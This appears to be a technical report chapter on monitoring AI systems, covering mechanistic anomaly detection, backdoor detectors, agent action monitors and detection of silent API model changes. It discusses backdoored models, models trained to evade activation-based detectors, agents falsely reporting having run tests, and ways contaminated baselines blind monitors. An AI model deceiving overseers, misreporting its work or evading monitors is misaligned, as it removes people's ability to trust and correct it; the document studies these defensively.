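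Human review can keep known events out of the baseline altogether. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes recalculating each user's baseline on a fixed schedule, such as daily, from a recent period, such as 14 days. Flagged logons stay out of the baseline until someone has resolved them. Harmless ones are then put back, while malicious ones stay out permanently and serve as labelled examples.

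Leaving the harmless cases out of the baseline would raise the false-alarm rate, as deleting unchecked suspects does, but here the rate would rise again with every update. With an alarm at two standard deviations, it would go from 4.6% to 7.8% after the first update. Reviewers who saw only flagged cases would also miss the slow rise in the pump's vibration, so they need a random sample of unflagged readings too, and a reference from before the rise to compare them with.

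Rolling back to an earlier version limits the damage when the baseline has learned an event as normal. The operator saves dated copies of the model, its reference data and its threshold. If an engineer discovers on day 300 that a bearing began to wear on day 1, the operator can reload the version from day 0 and use it to score the stored readings again. The operator needs to estimate when the event began, and rolling back can't undo the harm of a late alarm.

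Saved versions are also useful before anyone has found a fault. The pump's rolling mean climbs from 0 to 5.49 by day 300, although no reading is ever more than 0.51 above it. An alarm set to trigger when the baseline has moved by a total of 3 since its last review would go off on day 176.

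## Monitoring AI models and agents

An operator can monitor an AI system's internal activity, the record of an agent's actions, or the answers of a model that another company runs. Each kind of monitoring needs a normal-operation set, which is unusually hard to collect for AI systems. An engineer can open a pump to check that it is sound, but an AI model can give a correct answer for the wrong reason, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a case belongs in the set.

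### The normal reason for an output

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, and an AI model predicts that the vault's cameras will show the diamond over the next hour. The same predicted pictures may rest on the diamond staying where it is, or on a thief tampering with the cameras so that the diamond only seems to be there.

Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell these cases apart in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out. The proposal has four steps:

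1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own computation, of why it predicts a diamond in those cases. This is the "normal reason".
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

Video of a diamond might normally look the same from one frame to the next because the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but this explanation fails. It would fail even if the fake were a perfect replica, atom for atom, because the explanation covers atoms that stay in place despite small disturbances, and the thief replaced them all.

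Most of the monitors described so far check whether an observation is unusual. ARC's method instead checks whether the model processed it in an unusual way, since a model can process a strange input as usual or an ordinary-looking one differently. ARC hoped that this would help with a model that gives honest answers during training only because it has to, and later gives false ones on purpose. The false answers might look as plausible as the honest ones, but different parts of the computation would explain them.

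In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations in large models would prove impossible, so experimenters have used statistical substitutes. ARC also suggested testing detectors on *backdoors*. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone trains into a model so that a particular trigger produces a particular output. Experimenters know which outputs came from the backdoor, so they can check a detector's results.

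### Detectors on "quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice, or one of a group of similar names, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained Bob, or a name from another group. A detector had to flag the cases in which the model used the shortcut.

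The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. An earlier version of the data had only one name for each rule, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. With more names, detection became harder or stayed about the same on every task but one.

Johnston and colleagues fitted many detectors to the trusted set. Some measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new case's internal activations and the trusted ones. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The table shows the chance that a case using the shortcut scored higher than a correctly handled one. Guessing would give 50%. "Best" is the highest result from any detector, chosen after testing.

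| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The models or the data can explain some of the failures. On a few other tasks, Llama never learned the second rule, so there was nothing to detect. In the population data, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, which could disrupt any detector, although those for Mistral still worked. The sentiment task is the clearest failure, because the models learned to treat the two groups of names differently but the average detector did no better than guessing.

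Combining several detectors may not help much. Across tasks and network layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts unfamiliar features. Detectors based on each part's contribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation-based detectors brought no improvement.

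### Comparing a case with trusted cases

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, leave the activations aside. They change the model slightly and see which of its outputs are affected together:

1. Make a thousand or more altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while keeping it close to the original and good at handling clean data.
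2. For each copy, measure how improbable the original model's output has become. This number is the *loss*. Do this for the new case and for every trusted case.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new case's losses and those of each trusted case.
4. Average the correlations. A low average means that the trusted cases don't account for the output, so the monitor flags it.

In this invented example, the model calls all three photographs an aeroplane, the last one only because of a trigger pattern in the corner.

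| Photograph | Loss, copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Aeroplane, new | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trigger pattern | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two aeroplanes depend on the same parts of the model, such as whatever detects wings, while the trigger depends on something else. Damage to the shared parts therefore raises the loss on both aeroplanes.

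For small changes, the covariance between the losses of cases z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ(z) shows which changes to the weights affect case z most, and H shows how sharply the loss on trusted data curves as the weights change. The constants β and γ control how far the copies differ from the original. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact to go unnoticed, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect trusted cases, which makes the covariance small.

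Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this argument on a network with only about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions of change accounted for 90% of the effect on the loss, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to be above 1, and it was 1.15, which is a narrow margin. Nobody has calculated this quantity for a large model.

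#### Results on planted backdoors

The language models in the main tests produced a hostile sentence when the trigger appeared. The competing methods in the table all use activations, and the scores mean the same as in the quirky-model test.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best rival | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
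| Gemma 2 2B, the user is a software engineer | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to keep its activations looking normal | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

Detectors that rely on activations can be evaded, and these experiments did not include a model trained to evade functional attribution itself.

On image models, the comparison covered 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset. Blocking the backdoor raises the score and mistakes on clean images lower it. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The best version of functional attribution that judges each image as it arrives averaged 0.93, and the best rival averaged 0.83. Another version, which needs all the test images at once and can group those with the same trigger, averaged 0.97. The thresholds for functional attribution and the best rival were chosen to maximise the score on the test data, which an operator couldn't do in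 advance. When only 0.1% of the model's training images carried the trigger, the best scores for functional attribution fell to 0.63 when judging images one at a time and 0.70 when judging them all at once, and the best score among the rivals fell to 0.59.

The evidence beyond backdoors is weaker. The method scored 86.5% at spotting pictures that differ only moderately from the training data, while a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 90.6%. It also separated the two rules in a set of quirky models, but those models did arithmetic, on which Johnston and colleagues' detectors already worked well. It has not been tested on the sentiment task.

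Functional attribution is also slow. On an H100, a powerful AI chip, it takes about 26 seconds to check one case from the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Checking a million requests a day would require about 300 of these chips running continuously. On the smaller Gemma model, functional attribution took 12 seconds per case, while the activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast detector on every case and using functional attribution on the cases that detector flags.

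#### When the trusted set contains the backdoor

ARC's proposal assumes that the diamond is genuine in every reference case. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when a similar assumption is wrong, using one image model with one kind of backdoor. They replaced part of the trusted set with images that contained a trigger. The second version in the table averages the correlations separately for each class of object and keeps the highest average.

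| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all trusted cases | Best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| 1%, same trigger | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 2%, same trigger | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| 5%, same trigger | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| 5%, a different trigger | 98.3% | 99.7% |

The loss is modest, especially for the plain average, because one contaminated case in twenty can raise an average correlation only slightly. Using only the best-matching class gives contaminated images more influence if they are concentrated in one class. Contamination with a different trigger did no harm, which agrees with the earlier finding that past events mainly hide similar later ones.

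These scores don't reflect the choice of threshold, where contamination can do much more damage. If the operator sets a strict threshold using the same contaminated set, the monitor can miss most triggered images even though it ranks nearly all of them above the clean ones.

### Learning from an agent's actions

An agent's actions are easier to record than its internal activity. A typical record lists the tools the agent used, what it sent to each and what came back. Fernandez's monitor, which tracked gradual drift, summarised only the mix of tools, their risk ratings and the depth of delegation. Three newer systems also use the content or order of the steps:

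- Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on good records.
- Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, derived rules from normal records.
- Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, mainly trained classifiers on labelled examples of ordinary and attacked sessions, so most of them did not learn from normal data alone.

| Monitor | Training data | Events in the test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
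|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | 5,752 good records | Steps that GPT-5 added to good records | 91% | About 5% |
| Advani | The same | 3,802 attacked sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark | 86% | Not measured |
| Advani | The same | 184 failures of groups of agents | 92% | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Normal records of two demonstration agents | Misuse and faulty tool answers, made up for the test | 71–97% | 1–36% |
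| Liu and colleagues | Normal records of a company's agent | 140 disturbances planted by the company's own testers | 94% | Not reported |
| Zavrak, best classifier | Labelled sessions from RAS-Eval | Attacks during tasks absent from training | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, same type of classifier | Labelled sessions from ATBench | Unsafe sessions from ATBench | 64% | 27% |

Advani and Liu et al. don't state their false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from the reported precision and detection rates. Nearly all of the events were synthetic or deliberately planted, but the 184 failures come from logs of agents that went wrong without a planted fault.

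#### A network that learns good plans

Trajectory Guard trains a network on good records. One part of the network turns the user's task into 128 numbers, and another does the same for the plan's sequence of steps. Training moves each task close to its own plan and away from the plans for other tasks, so a plan that doesn't suit the task ends up far from it. The network also has to rebuild the sequence from its 128 numbers, which should be difficult for a badly ordered plan. Training on both goals gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for rebuilding alone.

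GPT-5 made the anomalies by adding one to three unsuitable steps to a good plan. In one example, an agent changing a family's phone contract also searches for new applications to download. Such a step is out of place, but it is very different from an agent hiding what it does. The anomalies were also longer than the original plans, which may have made them easier to detect. Advani acknowledges that synthetic anomalies risk making the test circular, and the threshold also came from anomalies that GPT-5 had written.

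The tests on outside benchmarks contained no ordinary sessions, so a program that raised an alarm every time would have scored 100%. RAS-Eval does include ordinary sessions, and Zavrak used 605 of them.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for an agent that rarely misbehaves. If one session in a thousand is an event, a monitor that catches 91% of events at this rate raises about 50 false alarms for each real event. The monitor takes 32 milliseconds per record, while the language models that Advani used as judges took between 557 and 892 milliseconds. The best of these judges was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95.

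#### Rules learned from normal records

TraceAegis first works out which tools normally follow which, and splits each record into short chains of steps. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each chain occurs. In the clinic example, complaints about a knee or an arm lead to the orthopaedic department. The monitor checks a new record in two stages:

1. Has each chain occurred before? If not, raise an alarm.
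2. Do the contents meet the conditions for that chain? If a patient with a painful foot goes to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of steps is familiar but the condition fails.

The results depend heavily on the language model that writes and checks the conditions. On the clinic agent, the version with DeepSeek-V3 caught 96% of events with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The version with the smaller Gemma 3 27B caught 93% but also flagged about 36% of normal records.

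The type of event that was harder to find varied by agent. On the clinic agent, four of the five versions of TraceAegis caught slightly more of the events with familiar steps but wrong contents than of the unfamiliar sequences. On a second agent, which handled purchase requests, every version caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences but only 64 to 130 of the 150 events with wrong contents. These two agents and the company's agent all followed fairly fixed procedures. An agent that solves open-ended problems would often use its tools in a new order for good reasons, and the first check would flag it each time.

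#### Attacks that leave the pattern of tools unchanged

The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change what an agent sends to a tool or receives from it, not which tools it chooses. Zavrak found that a classifier limited to tool names and similar outward features scored 64% at ranking attacked sessions above ordinary ones. The same type of classifier scored 92% when it could also use the contents of what was sent and received. A monitor like Fernandez's would probably miss many of these attacks. Even with the contents, a classifier caught only 37% of attacks that changed just the data the agent sends, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both what it sends and what it receives.

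Zavrak also shows that a test can easily overstate how well a monitor works. RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks, and if the same tasks appear in training and testing, a classifier can learn which tools belong to which task. A classifier that used only outward features scored 90% when the sessions were split at random, but 64% when none of the test tasks had appeared in training.

Some of this inflation may remain in the best results. All attacked sessions in RAS-Eval come from one language model, while the ordinary ones come from eight. A classifier that reads the sessions' contents could partly be recognising that model's style, and the benchmark has too few ordinary sessions from that model to check this.

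Zavrak also tried training a network on ordinary sessions alone before adding labels. With all the labels, this did about as well as training on labels from the start (93.9% against 94.4%). With a tenth of the labels, it did worse (68.6% against 80.0%). So for these attacks, learning from normal sessions first did not make up for having fewer labels, at least with this method.

### A changed model behind the same name

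Many companies use a language model only through an application programming interface (API), where they send text to a provider and get text back. The provider can replace the model, compress it to save money, or change its instructions while keeping the same name. Customers can't inspect the model, but they can ask it the same question every hour and look for a change in the answers.

#### Tracking log-probabilities

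A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers.

The numbers vary slightly even when the model is the same, because other customers' requests and the choice of machine affect the arithmetic. The method therefore compares averages over several replies:

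S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the earlier replies, b̄ᵢ is its average in the later ones, and n is the number of tokens. To judge whether S is unusually large, the program repeatedly mixes all the replies, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If 1 in 100 random divisions gives an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

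Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The score in the table is the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 67.0% | $146 |
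| Asking 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Log-probabilities after the letter "x" | 91.5% | $0.14 |

The method could reliably detect a single step of further training on one example. It could also detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Changes from LoRA, a form of training that needs fewer computing resources and alters the model much less, were hard for every method to detect.

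The annual cost of $0.14 covers one request an hour. Each test in the table used ten replies from each model, so at that rate a customer would need ten hours to collect the later group. Sending ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

The team then monitored 189 model interfaces from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Although the threshold was strict, requiring S to rise at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the interfaces the team could contact on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them.

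#### Questions with two equally likely answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, remove the need for log-probabilities. They look for *border inputs*, their term for short inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to start its response with either of two tokens.

These inputs are useful because of a setting called temperature, T, which controls how random the replies are. If the model's internal score for the first token exceeds its score for the second by δ, and no other token is in contention, the probability of the first is

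1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, δ is 0 and each appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the model raises δ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too little to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If δ had started at 1, the model would give the same reply at this lower temperature before and after the change.

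The monitor works as follows:

1. Send many one-token inputs three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce different replies.
2. Choose five of these and collect 50 replies to each as a reference.
3. At each check, send each input three more times and measure how far the new replies are from the reference proportions.

For a perfect tie, the distance is 0.5 if all three replies are the same and 0.17 if they split two to one. An unchanged model gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, so that result on one input is weak evidence of a change. It gives three identical replies on all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks.

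This method scored 90% on altered versions of nine models and cost about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competing method that also used only the text of the replies scored 88% at a cost of $67 a year. A single step of further training was slightly harder to detect, with a score of 87%.

About three-quarters of 131 commercial interfaces had at least one border input among the first 1,000 to 2,000 the team tried. In a separate trial, the team checked 53 interfaces once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of these in its public changelog, which said that requests for one Mistral model would go to a different, larger one. The other seven may also be real, but without outside confirmation the study can't establish a false-alarm rate from them.

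#### A change in the model or a change in its conduct

Neither test shows whether a change matters. A new graphics chip and a new tendency to deceive people could both set off the alarm. Kaplan (2026) measured conduct in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by asking two small models about topics such as accepting shutdown or gaining more resources than a task required. Another AI model sorted the answers. Kaplan trained copies of both models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared their answers.

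The Llama model's answers got worse as the share of harmful advice increased. The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons step by step before it answers. Its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, although measurements of its internal activity had shifted steadily. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, its answers shifted too. A customer who tested such a model only with its reasoning on could miss the change, then encounter it after turning the reasoning off to save money.

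### Misconduct in the normal records

Suppose a company treats 10,000 past agent sessions as normal because nobody complained about them. In 100 of them, the agent reported that it had run a test when it hadn't. If the company uses these sessions to set the monitor's alarm threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the monitor will flag only about one in ten later sessions with such a false report, even if it ranks every one of them above every honest session.

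A system can also go wrong for some time before anyone finds out. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some replies from its Claude models worse in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. They were technical errors, not misconduct by the model, but anyone who collected reference cases during those weeks could have included faulty replies without knowing it.

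One bad record may be enough to make a rule-based monitor miss later ones. TraceAegis accepts any chain of steps that has occurred before, and later records can add to the accepted relationships between tools but never remove them. If an agent once sent a customer file to an outside address and nobody noticed, that sequence would pass the first check from then on. The second check should be less affected by a single bad record, because the language model that summarises the conditions is instructed to keep those found in most records and drop outliers. Liu and colleagues did not test either check with contaminated records, nor did Advani test Trajectory Guard with them.

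### A model that has always misbehaved

Suppose an agent has made false reports in 5% of its sessions since its first day. The reference records then contain false reports at the same rate as every later month, so a CUSUM monitor has no evidence of a change to accumulate, however long it runs. A frozen baseline doesn't help, because it was recorded when the agent was already making false reports.

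The tests for changes in a model have the same limit. They compare a model with its own past, so misconduct or any other fault that stays constant gives a difference of zero. Kaplan uses this to check the method, since two samples of an unchanged model should show no drift. Kaplan also points out that the same subtraction cancels any constant bias in the judging model.

Functional attribution compares a case with trusted cases, not with the past, so it could still work if people have checked the trusted set well. A reviewer could compare the agent's reports with the test server's log and use only the honest sessions as the reference. False reports might then stand out if the model's internal processing is different when it produces them. If false reports remain in the trusted set, the losses on new false reports will rise and fall with the losses on those, and the score will look more normal.

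If the agent misbehaves in every session, the company has no honest sessions to collect. It could use records from another model or from human staff as its reference, but many of the differences would only reflect another way of working. It would do better to count the false reports directly from the server log and compare that number with zero instead of with last month's figure.
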